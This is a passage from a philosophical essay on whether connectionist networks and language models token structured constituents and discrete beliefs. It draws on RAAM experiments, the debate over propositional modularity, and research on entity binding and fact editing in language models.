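The part of this about vectors is persuasive, but the part about weights is much less so. It was reasonable to say that Jack's vector is present in (4, 3, −2, 1) because a later unit can respond to it and to nothing else. Nothing comparable is true of the program's steps. The reversing network changes two signs, and none of its states corresponds to having extracted the lover but not yet the beloved. Under Guarini's test for implementation, the higher-level account must give a complete and precise algorithm for how the system changes over time. A three-step program fails that test for a network that takes one step. It therefore seems possible for a network to token the constituents of a thought and use them without a Classical process. Experiments on structure-sensitive processing have since explored this possibility.

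If Tetzlaff were also right about the weights, that would weaken only the claim that connectionism and the language of thought are rivals. Distributed patterns would be tokens with constituents, which is more than the representational theory requires. Aydede rejects the assumption behind the dispute and argues that a language of thought does not need separately tokened parts.

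## Can a network use structure that it does not store as separate parts?

Fodor and McLaughlin held that a constituent that isn't tokened can't cause anything. If a vector's effects did depend on such a constituent, they wrote, "that's a miracle". Aydede found no other argument for this claim in their paper and takes it to be empirical, so an experiment could refute it. The experiment needs a network whose codes for complex expressions don't contain separate codes for the parts. The network must then process these codes in a way that depends on the parts, without first extracting the parts.

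### Compressing a tree

Most of these experiments use codes from recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM), which the computer scientist Jordan Pollack invented. A RAAM keeps every code the same size, whereas tensor products grow with each level of nesting. In the four-unit scheme for Jack and Jill, a thought that fills a role inside another thought takes eight units, and the next level takes sixteen.

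Pollack's *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* describes two networks that learn together, a compressor and a reconstructor. Suppose that A, B and the word "and" each have a code of ten units. The compressor takes all thirty activity levels as input and produces ten, from which the reconstructor has to reproduce the original thirty. Backpropagation, a learning procedure, adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce the difference between the reconstructor's output and the original input. When they match, the ten-unit pattern can serve as the code for "A and B". This code is the same size as the code for A, so it can go back into the compressor as one part of "(A and B) and C". To unpack a code, the reconstructor splits it into its parts, then splits those parts, and stops when it reaches patterns that stand for single items.

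One code can hold several others of its own size. Pollack illustrates this with a function that interleaves the digits of two numbers. In decimal form, 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324, and taking every other digit recovers them. Each level of nesting needs more digits, though, and real units have limited precision. Pollack's first network, with ten units in its middle layer, learned seven trees of grammatical categories and could represent only 32 new ones.

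A system might also use the structure of the interleaved number without separating it into 0.12 and 0.34. Swapping each pair of neighbouring digits turns 0.1324 into 0.3142, which is the code for the same two numbers in reverse order.

### From active to passive

Pollack tried a reversal of this kind. A RAAM with sixteen units in its middle layer encoded sixteen thoughts of the form "x loved y", where x and y were each John, Mary, Pat or a man. Pollack then trained a second network on twelve of these to turn the code for "x loved y" into the code for "y loved x". It got the other four right, though it had no built-in machinery for finding x and y and moving them.

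*Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers 1993) describes a larger experiment, first published in 1990. Five names and five verbs gave 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", each with a passive counterpart, such as "Michael is loved by John". Every word had a code of thirteen units. A RAAM with 39 input units, 13 in the middle and 39 output units learned to encode and decode all 250 sentences. An active sentence took one round of compression, but a passive sentence took more because the RAAM first had to compress "is loved" and "by John" into one code each, then combine these with the code for "Michael".

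A separate network, with three layers of thirteen units, learned to turn the compressed code of an active sentence directly into the compressed code of its passive. Chalmers trained it on 75 randomly chosen pairs and tested it on the other 50 active sentences. The RAAM decoded all 50 outputs to the right passive sentence. A network trained from passive to active also scored 100%.

Chalmers took this as a direct counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin. He grants that a network that first unpacked the sentence would merely implement a Classical procedure, but this one turned one encoded sentence into another in a single pass. It also could not have just memorized the pairs, because that would not have helped with sentences outside the training set.

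The transformation network had not been trained on the 50 test sentences, but the RAAM that encoded them had. When Chalmers trained a RAAM on only a sample of the sentences, it generalized much less well to the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the codes chosen for the words, and reports 100% generalization with different codes. This suggests that the poor generalization isn't inherent in RAAMs, but also that the success depended partly on the experimenter's choice of codes.

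### How new were the new sentences?

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, asks how much novelty such tests involve. A network is *weakly* systematic, in Hadley's terms, if it can handle new sentences after meeting every word in every grammatical position. It is *strongly* systematic if it can also handle words in positions where they never appeared during training. (An intermediate grade, quasi-systematicity, covers new embedded sentences whose words have already occupied the same positions in simple ones.)

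People are strongly systematic. Hadley imagines a child at the zoo whose mother points and says, "This is an otter." The child may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without ever having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

Networks had passed only easier tests, in which the words had almost certainly appeared in the same positions during training. Hadley examines a model by St. John and McClelland that learned from 1,750 sentences and correctly interpreted 97% of 250 new ones. Each noun appeared in a given position in 200 of the 2,000 possible sentences. For the noun never to have appeared there in training, all 200 of those sentences would have had to be among the 250 test sentences, which is next to impossible with random selection. The same reasoning applies to Chalmers's experiment. A given name is the subject of 25 of the 125 active sentences, and the chance that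 all 25 were among the 50 held back is about one in a trillion.

This matters for tokening as well as for learning. A network that has met every word in every position could succeed by learning separately what to do with each of five subjects, five verbs and five objects. Its performance would then not show that John the subject and John the object were tokens of one type. Smolensky's coffee patterns raised the same problem.

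Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, set out to meet Hadley's standard. Their network, an extension of the RAAM design, learned to turn "if A then B" into the logically equivalent "not-A or B", and back. Four symbols, *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, gave 288 such inferences. They trained the network on the 126 that did not contain *s*, and it got all 162 of the others right in five runs with different random starting weights. In another test, they left out of training only the inferences in which *s* stood to the left of a connective, and the network again made no errors.

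The result depends on how the new symbol got its code. Niklasson and van Gelder argue, reasonably, that nobody can use a new word without some idea of what sort of word it is. So they used a second network to generate the codes, and gave it the information that *s* was a proposition, like *p*, *q* and *r*. *Constituent similarity and systematicity* (Phillips, 2000) reports that Hadley called the result a borderline case, objecting that the network had been trained on every combination of the other symbols and that the code for *s* happened to fall between the codes for *p* and *q*.

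Phillips doubts that similar codes can explain systematicity in general. Someone who learns that John painted the chair red can say what colour the chair is, and can do the same for green. A network may manage this too if its codes for colours are similar. But people can also answer when John paints the chair mango, or *aka* (Japanese for red), a word an English speaker may never have seen. The network's code for mango presumably resembles its codes for other fruits, so what it learned about colours might not carry over to mango.

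A Classical rule has a variable that can take any symbol. The operations in these networks work over a region of vector space and extend to a new constituent if its code falls inside that region. Within the region, one operation covers many cases, including cases it was never fitted to, so the networks are sensitive to structure, though within narrower limits than human thought seems to have.

### Were the parts there after all?

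Chalmers assumed that the compressed codes contained no separate tokens of "John" or "loves". Imre Balogh tested this in 1994 by damaging the codes. Hammerton (1998) reports in *Exploiting Holistic Computation* that Balogh set one unit at a time to zero, decoded the result and recorded which words came out wrong. Damaging any unit should slightly impair every word if all the units help to carry each word, but should spoil only one word if each word has its own units.

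Balogh found something much closer to the second pattern. Separate groups of units, with a couple of overlaps, encoded the contents of each position in the sentence, and another unit encoded whether the sentence was active or passive. The codes resembled the version of the Jack and Jill scheme in which each role has its own pool of units. Fodor and McLaughlin could therefore say that the parts were tokened whenever the whole was, so the network's ability to use the structure was not mysterious.

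Hammerton replies that the *process* was still unlike a Classical one. On Hammerton's definition, a computation is holistic if it acts on all of an object's constituents at once, without searching for them, even if the code stores them separately. This seems right, and it makes Chalmers's network an actual example of a possibility the tensor product debate left open, that a network could use tokened constituents without a Classical process. The experiment is much weaker evidence that untokened constituents can have effects.

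Other networks may provide better evidence. Hammerton points out that Chalmers's task was simple enough to allow such a tidy solution. Lonnie Chrisman looked for individual units that carried specific information in a related network that translated between English and Spanish, and found only a slight and inconsistent tendency. But codes of that kind have been harder to use. Hammerton tried to repeat Chalmers's experiment with a version of RAAM that takes in items one at a time, and concluded that this version was a less effective basis for holistic processing than it had first appeared.

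Another limitation of Balogh's test is that it checks for parts only in individual units. It would therefore miss them in the other Jack and Jill scheme, which spreads both names over all four units but lets later units respond to Jack just as selectively.

### Gödel numbers

Aydede thinks it shouldn't matter whether the parts are separate. A logical system is abstract, and its atomic sentences, operations for building complex sentences from simpler ones, and rules of inference don't require any particular notation. A notation needs criteria that assign each token to at most one atomic type. It also needs a way of combining symbols that always gives different results for different inputs and allows a mechanical procedure to recover those inputs.

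Writing symbols side by side does this, but so does the logician Kurt Gödel's numbering scheme for formulas. In a miniature version, let A be 1, B be 2 and C be 3. The code for "*x* and *y*" is 2^*x* × 3^*y*, and the code for "*x* or *y*" is 5^*x* × 7^*y*. So "A and B" is 2¹ × 3², or 18, while "B and A" is 2² × 3¹, or 12, and "A or B" is 5¹ × 7², or 245. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors. Those of 18 are one 2 and two 3s, so it can only be the code for "A and B". A code can also be part of a longer formula, so "(A and B) and C" is 2¹⁸ × 3³, or 7,077,888.

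The numeral "18" doesn't contain the numeral "2", which stands for B. It does contain "1", which stands for A, but only by accident, as "Jill" contains "ill". Still, Aydede sees no reason to deny that 18 *has* a structure rather than merely representing one, since it meets every condition that a written formula meets. A RAAM would meet them too, if it reliably gave different expressions different codes and could always recover the parts. Aydede says it is not at all obvious that a RAAM can do this, and leaves the question to experiment.

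Aydede's conclusion challenges both sides of the debate. He argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's own definition of a Classical architecture requires only combinatorial structure and processes that respond to it, so any system with both has a language of thought, however it realizes them. Tim van Gelder had argued that connectionists could accept compositional representations and still reject the language of thought, because their networks implement the structure differently. On Aydede's account, if the networks work as claimed, they are new and interesting examples of the Classical architecture they were supposed to replace.

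A classicist can answer that being able to recover structure from a representation doesn't show that the representation has that structure. If someone numbered Chalmers's 250 sentences at random, anyone with the list could recover the words of a sentence from its number, but it would be strange to say that the number 137 has a subject and a verb. Gödel's scheme is uniform, as the tape recording of a chord is, but whoever does the encoding supplies the rule, and the rule doesn't enable the number 18 to affect anything by virtue of having B as a part.

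Aydede agrees that recovery is only half of what a language of thought needs, and that processes must also respond to the structure. Gödel numbers allow some of this. Multiplying by 3 turns any conjunction that ends in B into the corresponding one that ends in C, so 18 becomes 54, and the machine never has to produce the number 2 as a separate result. But the machine must multiply only when the second member is B. It can test for this by checking that the number is divisible by 9 and not by 27, which is true of all and only the conjunctions that end in B. Such a machine would be responding to a property that all those codes share. The classicist can call that property a token of B in an extended sense, or can insist on a separable part and explain why one is needed when the machine can already use the shared property.

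I think the first answer is better for the classicist, though it effectively gives up Fodor and McLaughlin's definition. A shared physical property can satisfy Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for physical structures in the brain, if that demand is read fairly loosely. The Classical view then requires only that something physical recur whenever the constituent does and affect what happens next, and the random list does not meet this requirement.

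Chalmers also answers Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that connectionism permits systematic minds but doesn't make systematicity a law. Brains, too, would lose their systematicity if rewired, so any such law concerns how minds develop under normal conditions. A connectionist should therefore identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces networks with that property. Chalmers admits that connectionists had done only the first.

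### Structure that larger networks learn

In their 2019 paper *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, Tom McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether training leads to something similar in networks that were not designed to use tensor products. They took networks that had learned to compress a sequence of digits into one vector and then reproduce the sequence. They searched for filler vectors (one for each digit) and role vectors (one for each position) whose products would add up to the network's own vectors. Then they gave these sums to the network's decoder in place of the original vectors.

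The substitution worked very well for digit sequences, so the sums had captured what the decoder needed. But in four models trained on ordinary sentences, a role scheme that ignored word order accounted for most of their vectors, and more elaborate schemes improved the fit only slightly. Training alone can therefore produce vectors with constituents in Smolensky's sense, but a network may not develop them if its task depends little on who did what to whom.

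Language models have to keep track of which parts of a text go together. They store a separate activation vector at each layer for every word or word fragment. After reading that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, a model has distinct vectors at the positions of all four names, just as the names would occupy different places on a page. The open question is how the model links Alice to France.

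In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that the models add a kind of tag. The vectors for Alice and France contain one extra component, and those for Bob and Thailand contain another. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags and used it to swap the people's tags but not the countries'. The models then answered as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. Swapping the countries' tags as well restored the original answers.

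This is better evidence of causal efficacy than Chalmers had, because the experimenters changed the binding without changing the names. The tag is also a good candidate for a repeatable type, since the same tag can bind different people to different places. Yet it occurs only as one term in a sum, spread over units that also carry other information. The names meet Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for separate tokens, but the tags that bind them do not, and the models' answers depend on both.

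The account is probably too simple for longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger found that models retrieve a bound item partly by its place in the order of items, which works for short lists but becomes unreliable in the middle of long ones. Models compensate with two other mechanisms. If the text says that Ann loves pie and the question is who loves pie, a model can look for whatever is bound to "pie", or it can follow a more direct pointer to "Ann". If retrieval depends on several mechanisms, no single component is *the* token of the connection between Ann and pie, and swapping one component may change the answer in some contexts but not in others.

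## Can one stored belief act on its own when all share the same weights?

A pattern of activity lasts only while a network is processing something, but a belief can last for decades. Fodor held that a belief nobody is currently thinking about need only be a disposition to produce a token. But people often explain what someone did by citing one long-held belief among thousands. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that a network that stores all its information in one set of weights contains nothing that could be singled out in this way.

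### Clouseau's inference

Inspector Clouseau believes that the butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and returned on the morning train. Clouseau also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either of these last two beliefs is enough to show that the butler is lying, and Clouseau concludes that he is. On the common-sense view, Clouseau could have reasoned from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train or both, and there is usually a fact about which he used.

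Ramsey and colleagues call the assumption behind this *propositional modularity*. On this assumption, beliefs and other attitudes are functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. They are discrete because a person can gain or lose them one at a time, and because one can have effects while another is inactive. Henry, for example, wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. They are interpretable because psychological generalizations group people by what they believe.

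Older models of memory fit this assumption easily. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. A programmer can delete one node without changing the others, and a search can finish without activating the node for "Cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of connectionist network, then nothing in us is functionally discrete in the way beliefs must be, so beliefs don't exist. They took no position on whether human memory does work that way, and they expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument as a reason to reject connectionism. They also limited it to networks that spread information widely over the weights, have hidden units (those between input and output) with no clear meaning of their own, and are proposed as theories of psychology and not merely of its hardware.

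### Sixteen facts about dogs, cats and fish

Their demonstration, Network A, has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Eight input units encode an animal and the other eight encode something it might have, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. They trained the network by backpropagation on sixteen propositions, ten true and six false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition ("Fish have gills") and below 0.1 for every false one ("Cats have fins"). It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

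The network has 68 weights, plus a constant for each hidden and output unit, and many of them contribute to every answer. Ramsey and colleagues say that it therefore "makes no sense" to ask whether the stored belief that dogs have paws helped produce the answer about fur. They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no part of the difference corresponded to the extra fact. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but when they are described in terms of units and weights, they have no common feature that could be used in a scientific law.

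The comparison between Networks A and B is weaker than it looks because Network B was trained separately, rather than made by adding a belief to Network A. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even if they learn the same facts, so the differences between A and B may have little to do with the belief about fish eggs.

The input codes allow us to add a belief to Network A cleanly. "Have eggs" switches on the ninth and tenth input units, which are off in all sixteen original propositions, so changing the weights from those two units can't alter any of the old answers. "Fish have eggs" differs from "Fish have fins" only in having these two units on in place of the fourteenth. If we copy the fourteenth unit's four weights to the ninth unit and set the tenth unit's weights to zero, the hidden units receive the same input from both sentences, and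 the network classifies "Fish have eggs" as true. It also classifies "Dogs have eggs" and "Cats have eggs" as false, as it does the corresponding sentences about fins. Restoring the eight weights removes the belief.

But this belief would be discrete because it was stored locally, and Ramsey and colleagues had excluded local storage from their argument. Pairs such as "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" are harder cases because their codes share six of their eight active units.

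They also consider the suggestion that the belief that dogs have fur is the pattern that the sentence produces in the hidden units, which was (21, 75, 73, 12) in Network A. They answer that the pattern disappears as soon as the network processes another input, whereas a belief can last for years, as your belief that kangaroos are marsupials probably has. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but they argue that all such dispositions rest on the same weights, so one can't be active while another is inactive.

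Storing beliefs in shared weights is no problem for Fodor while a belief is dormant. But on his view, when Clouseau uses his belief about the train, a token with that content has to occur. A network that answers a question in a single forward pass may never produce such a token.

### Would he have concluded it anyway?

The philosopher Andy Clark had already questioned the step from connectionism to eliminativism, the view that beliefs do not exist. In *Beyond Eliminativism* (1989), he argued that a good high-level description can group physically very different mechanisms. The belief that dogs have fur could then be a useful category for psychology even if the networks that share it have no pattern of weights in common. He later added in *Dealing in Futures* that talk of beliefs describes the abilities of a whole person, and that the inner causes of those abilities may be scattered over many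 subsystems.

This is a good answer to the complaint that Networks A and B have nothing in common. It helps less with Clouseau, whose general abilities may be the same whichever belief led him to his conclusion.

In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich reports and criticizes a separate proposal Clark made for such cases. Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur, but not without the belief that there had been a crash. The test doesn't require a separate inner state for each belief.

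Stich replied that the test can give the wrong result when a person has several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau reasoned from his belief about the train and never thought of the hotel. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the train belief was not a cause. Stich added that people often have several such beliefs.

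Clark later took a different view in *Associative Engines*, denying that common sense has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. In *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich (1994) objected, I think rightly, that philosophers, including Stich, had been making claims about what ordinary people think about beliefs without doing the empirical work that alone could settle the question.

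### Two beliefs in four weights

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel offered a more direct reply in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology* (1994): a network in which one belief acts and another does not, though both use the same weights. They were arguing against the inference that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, then every representation encoded in them is active too. According to Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), their very simple network allows a single distributed representation to be added or deleted.

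An even smaller network shows that the inference fails. Let two input units feed two output units through four weights. The input (1, 1) asks about the hotel and (1, −1) asks about the train. The output (2, 4) means that the hotel is closed, and (4, 2) means that the train is out of service. We can store each belief as a grid of four numbers and add the two grids to get the network's weights:

| | From input 1 | From input 2 |
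|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 (hotel) + 2 (train) = 3 | 1 (hotel) − 2 (train) = −1 |
| To output 2 | 2 (hotel) + 1 (train) = 3 | 2 (hotel) − 1 (train) = 1 |

Every weight now carries both beliefs. When the input is (1, 1), the outputs are 3 − 1 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, which is the hotel answer. The train belief contributes 2 − 2 = 0 to the first output and 1 − 1 = 0 to the second, even though it is in every weight the network is using. When the input is (1, −1), the hotel belief contributes nothing.

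Another unit, for "the butler is lying", sums the two outputs and fires if the total exceeds 5. Either belief alone gives it a total of 6. The input (2, 0), which is the sum of the two questions, uses both beliefs and gives it 12. So the network can reach its verdict from the hotel belief, the train belief or both, and the three cases differ in what actually happens inside it. We can tell them apart without asking what the network would have done if it lacked one of the beliefs, so Stich's objection to Clark does not apply.

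One can split the same four weights into other pairs of grids, just as one can split Smolensky's vectors into other sums. But this split is the only one where each grid responds to its own question and not to the other.

A critic could object that this network doesn't really combine distributed storage with discrete causal roles, because the weights are distributed but not discrete, and the inputs keep the beliefs separate. The objection is partly right. The two beliefs don't interfere because their inputs are at right angles, and with only two input units, no third input can be at right angles to both. If we add a third belief that responds to (1, 0), it will also contribute to the answers about the hotel and the train. But Ramsey and colleagues claimed that questions about separate causal roles have no clear meaning in a network with shared weights, and in this network they have a clear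 meaning and an exact answer. In a larger network with overlapping inputs, the answer may be that several beliefs contributed to different degrees.

### Does common sense care?

Egan accepts that common sense is committed to something like propositional modularity, though she notes that people seldom lose exactly one belief, since someone who forgets having unplugged the phone also forgets having unplugged something. But she denies that a discrete belief needs a discrete realization. She points out that Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for moving from "no separate part of the network represents this proposition" to "the representation of this proposition plays no causal role".

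Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. The gene has a distinct effect in genetics, but the complicated structure that realizes it may have no special significance in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists traced the disease in the 1950s to a change in one amino acid of haemoglobin. Egan also cites evidence that children can competently attribute beliefs by the age of six or seven. Nothing suggests that these children have any view about how beliefs are realized, and Egan concludes that common sense includes no such view either.

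If Clouseau in fact reasoned from his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel, something inside him must make that true, because two Clouseaus alike in every inner detail could hardly differ in which belief they reasoned from. The inner difference can be scattered and hard to describe. Egan is right that six-year-olds have no theory of cognitive architecture, but common sense still makes a small assumption about what is inside the head, and that assumption could be false.

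Stich came to doubt the last step of the eliminativist argument, from "common sense is badly wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs". When Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, nobody concluded that Ptolemy's planets did not exist, but chemists did conclude that phlogiston does not exist. In 1990 Ramsey and colleagues called the choice between these outcomes a judgment call. A year later Stich suspected that there was often no fact about which was correct. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993) add in *What is Folk Psychology?* that on some readings "folk psychology" is not a set of claims, so it can't be false.

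### Changing one fact in a language model

Ramsey and colleagues admitted that a network might have a hidden system for encoding propositions discretely, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They thought critics had to show that such a system was likely to exist. Researchers who edit facts in language models have come closest to showing this.

The best-known work on this question is *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first looked for the place where a model retrieves a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle. They corrupted the model's activations so that it no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to the middle layers' feedforward modules, which process each word's vector separately. They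 proposed that such a module works like a lookup table, with a vector for "Space Needle" as the key and a vector carrying information about the Space Needle as the value.

They then changed single facts by adding a matrix to one module's weights. As in the Clouseau network, each added matrix was the product of two vectors, one determining which inputs it responds to and the other what it adds to the output. They spread the change over the whole weight matrix, but chose it to disturb the module's response to other keys as little as possible.

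In tests on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, the edited model assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the question was reworded. To look for side effects, Meng and colleagues asked about other subjects for which the old answer was still correct. If they had moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, they could ask about other landmarks in Paris. The model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the new one 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning, which also changes weights that many facts share, succeeded on the target every time, but the score for the other subjects fell to 10.3%.

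So an edit can give a network a fairly discrete new belief, or something like one, without giving it separate storage. This doesn't show that the *old* fact was stored discretely, or that the edit replaced it. If editing works by altering the stored fact, it should work best in the layer where tracing finds that fact. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the tracing results were almost useless for predicting which layer was best to edit, and that edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little. An edit may therefore override the old association at any of several points between the question and the answer.

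A belief should also combine with other beliefs. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, mentions an encouraging example, in which a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin said that one passes the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. Edited models have done worse in systematic tests. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues, in *MQuAKE* (2023), asked questions that required combining an edited fact with another one. GPT-J answered about 43% of such questions correctly before editing. After editing with Meng's method, it gave the correct new answer to only about 8%, though it could usually state the edited fact itself. The model may store the same fact in several places, and the edit may change only some of them.

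More recent work has lowered estimates of how often editing even a single fact succeeds. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found an average success rate of 38.5% under realistic conditions, compared with about 96.8% in earlier evaluations. The earlier figure was higher mainly because those tests gave the model the correct earlier words of an answer while it produced the later ones. The methods also broke down when Yang and colleagues made a thousand successive edits. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) likewise describes the success of editing as illusory.

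Some researchers now measure the overlap between facts and try to work around it. AlphaEdit, a 2025 method by Junfeng Fang and colleagues, restricts each edit to directions that leave the module's response to a large sample of other facts unchanged. This applies the right-angle condition from the Clouseau network to a real model. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) uses the entanglement of representations to predict which other facts an edit will affect. If this works well, the side effects of an edit are predictable. They still differ from what people would expect, because an edit spreads to whatever has a similar key rather than to the consequences of the changed belief.

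### Tacit knowledge

We may also be able to explain a system's behaviour by what it knows even if it lacks propositional modularity. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described *tacit knowledge*, a condition between explicitly knowing a rule and merely conforming to it. A system with explicit knowledge contains a statement of the rule and uses it. A system that merely conforms gives the right outputs, perhaps because it has memorized each one. A system with tacit knowledge has no statement of the rule, but one internal mechanism is responsible for all the cases that the rule covers.

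Budding sets out Davies's three conditions with a network that answers questions about landmarks in Paris and Berlin.

1. *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must mean something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
2. *Causal systematicity.* A common causal factor must lead from all the inputs about the Eiffel Tower's location to the answer "Paris", and another from all those about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
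3. *Syntactic structure.* The inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share some property that brings the common factor into play.

Experiments can use the second condition to distinguish tacit knowledge from memorization. Changing a common factor should change the answers to every question about the Eiffel Tower, whereas changing one memorized pair should affect only that pair.

Davies thought that distributed networks fail the third condition, and therefore the second. He argued from Smolensky's coffee example that if a network has a different pattern for coffee in every context, no shared property can direct all thoughts about coffee to the same mechanism. In 1991 he argued that someone who infers that Oscar is unmarried because he is a bachelor, and does the same for Elmer, uses one grasp of the concept *bachelor* twice. He held that common sense requires a single underlying state to explain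 both inferences, and he drew the eliminativist conclusion that a creature without such states would not be a thinker. Egan replies that common sense requires only the shared ability, however the brain provides it.

Budding instead argues that language models can meet a weaker version of the third condition. In this version, a model must give inputs with similar meanings nearby vectors, and so process them with the same mechanism, but the inputs need not share an identical property. For causal systematicity, Budding relies on Meng's experiments, in which changing one association changed the answers to reworded questions and mostly did not affect answers to unrelated questions.

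Budding may concede too much to Davies in one respect. A language model's first layer looks up a fixed vector for each word or word fragment, so "coffee" gets the same vector whether the text describes coffee in a cup or in a can. Later layers add the context. Two questions that use the same name therefore do share an identical property at the input.

But this also weakens the editing evidence. The reworded questions in Meng's tests still contained the subject's name, and the edit responds to the model's state at the end of that name. The edit's success shows that one mechanism serves many sentences about "the Eiffel Tower", but not that it would also serve a description that never uses the name, as nearness in meaning was supposed to ensure. Meng and colleagues also note that the associations run in one direction, so a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the link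 from Seattle to the Space Needle, though people would ordinarily count these as one belief.

Budding calls the evidence preliminary. She notes that edits sometimes fail to generalize or change unrelated answers, that Hase's results cast doubt on where the common factors are, and that a factor may extend over several layers. These cautions are consistent with the better-supported conclusion that GPT-J has common causal factors for some associations between a name and an attribute. Something in a network with shared weights can therefore act on its own, but it is narrower than a belief because it depends on a particular name, works in one direction and often fails to combine with other information the model has stored.

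## Can a state's position in activation space fix what it means?

Editing experiments show what a network's states do, but not why a particular state is about the Eiffel Tower. In the four-unit table, we could swap "chimpanzee" and "kettle" without changing the network, though perhaps only because the patterns were arbitrary. A trained network usually gives chimpanzees and gorillas similar patterns and kettles a very different one, so a pattern might mean *chimpanzee* because of where it lies among the others.

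The philosopher Paul Churchland developed this idea into a theory of content called state-space semantics. Activation space has one axis for each unit, so every activation vector is a point in it. For Churchland, a concept is a region of that space. In *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019) draw this region with a prototype at its centre. One of Churchland's drawings shows a space of faces. A face's position along each axis represents one feature, such as the width of its nose, and faces that look alike lie close together. The drawing has three axes, but Churchland thought people's space for faces probably has at least twenty.

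Some psychological findings support the theory. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, credit it with explaining why people largely agree about which things are similar, why they identify a word faster just after a related one, and why some members of a category seem more typical than others.

### Whose axes?

We can say that your concept of a dog is close to mine only if both concepts are in the same space. In 1992, Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore asked what makes your space and mine the same. They argued that the two must at least have the same dimensions and that each dimension must mean the same thing for both of us, but sameness of meaning is what the theory was meant to explain.

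In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) ask where a dimension gets its meaning. If the nose-width axis means *nose width* because of its place in some further space, then the axes of that space need meanings too, and so on. If the axis gets its meaning from a causal link to noses of various widths, the regress stops. But then the concept *dog* could get its meaning from a causal link to dogs, and its position in the space would contribute nothing to that meaning.

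People also seem to differ in which dimensions their spaces have. Suppose you think that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space then has a dimension, nearness to Guadalajara, that mine lacks. Fodor and Lepore point out that the theory doesn't say how many such differences two people can have before their concepts of Nebraska stop being similar.

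### Comparing distances

Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed to ignore the axes. Their method measures the distance between every pair of points in one network, does the same in the other, and correlates the two lists. Here are three colours in a network with two units and in a network with three:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 6) |
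| Blue | (0, 6) | (4, 2, 0) |

In Network A, one unit is active only for orange and the other only for blue. In Network B, each unit is active for two of the colours. No unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other. Yet in both networks the distance is 3 from red to orange (in B, √(1² + 2² + 2²)), 6 from red to blue, and √45, or about 6.7, from orange to blue. The correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1. It would still be 1 if every activity level in Network B doubled, because correlation does not depend on scale.

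Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to the sense organs of four species. The first encoding was twelve readings of reflected light at different wavelengths. The second represented the same readings as 96 binary digits, and the third spread each reading over five units. The fourth, the "sequential" encoding, contained only the sample's number in a list that grouped the samples by colour.

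With three hidden units, networks that shared an encoding had correlations above 0.87. Correlations between networks with different encodings were above 0.8 among the first three encodings, and somewhat lower when one network used the sequential encoding. A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that used the same encoding had a mean correlation of 0.934. Their correlations with the arrangement of their inputs averaged only 0.23 for the light readings and 0.33 for the sequential encoding, so they weren't simply copying that arrangement.

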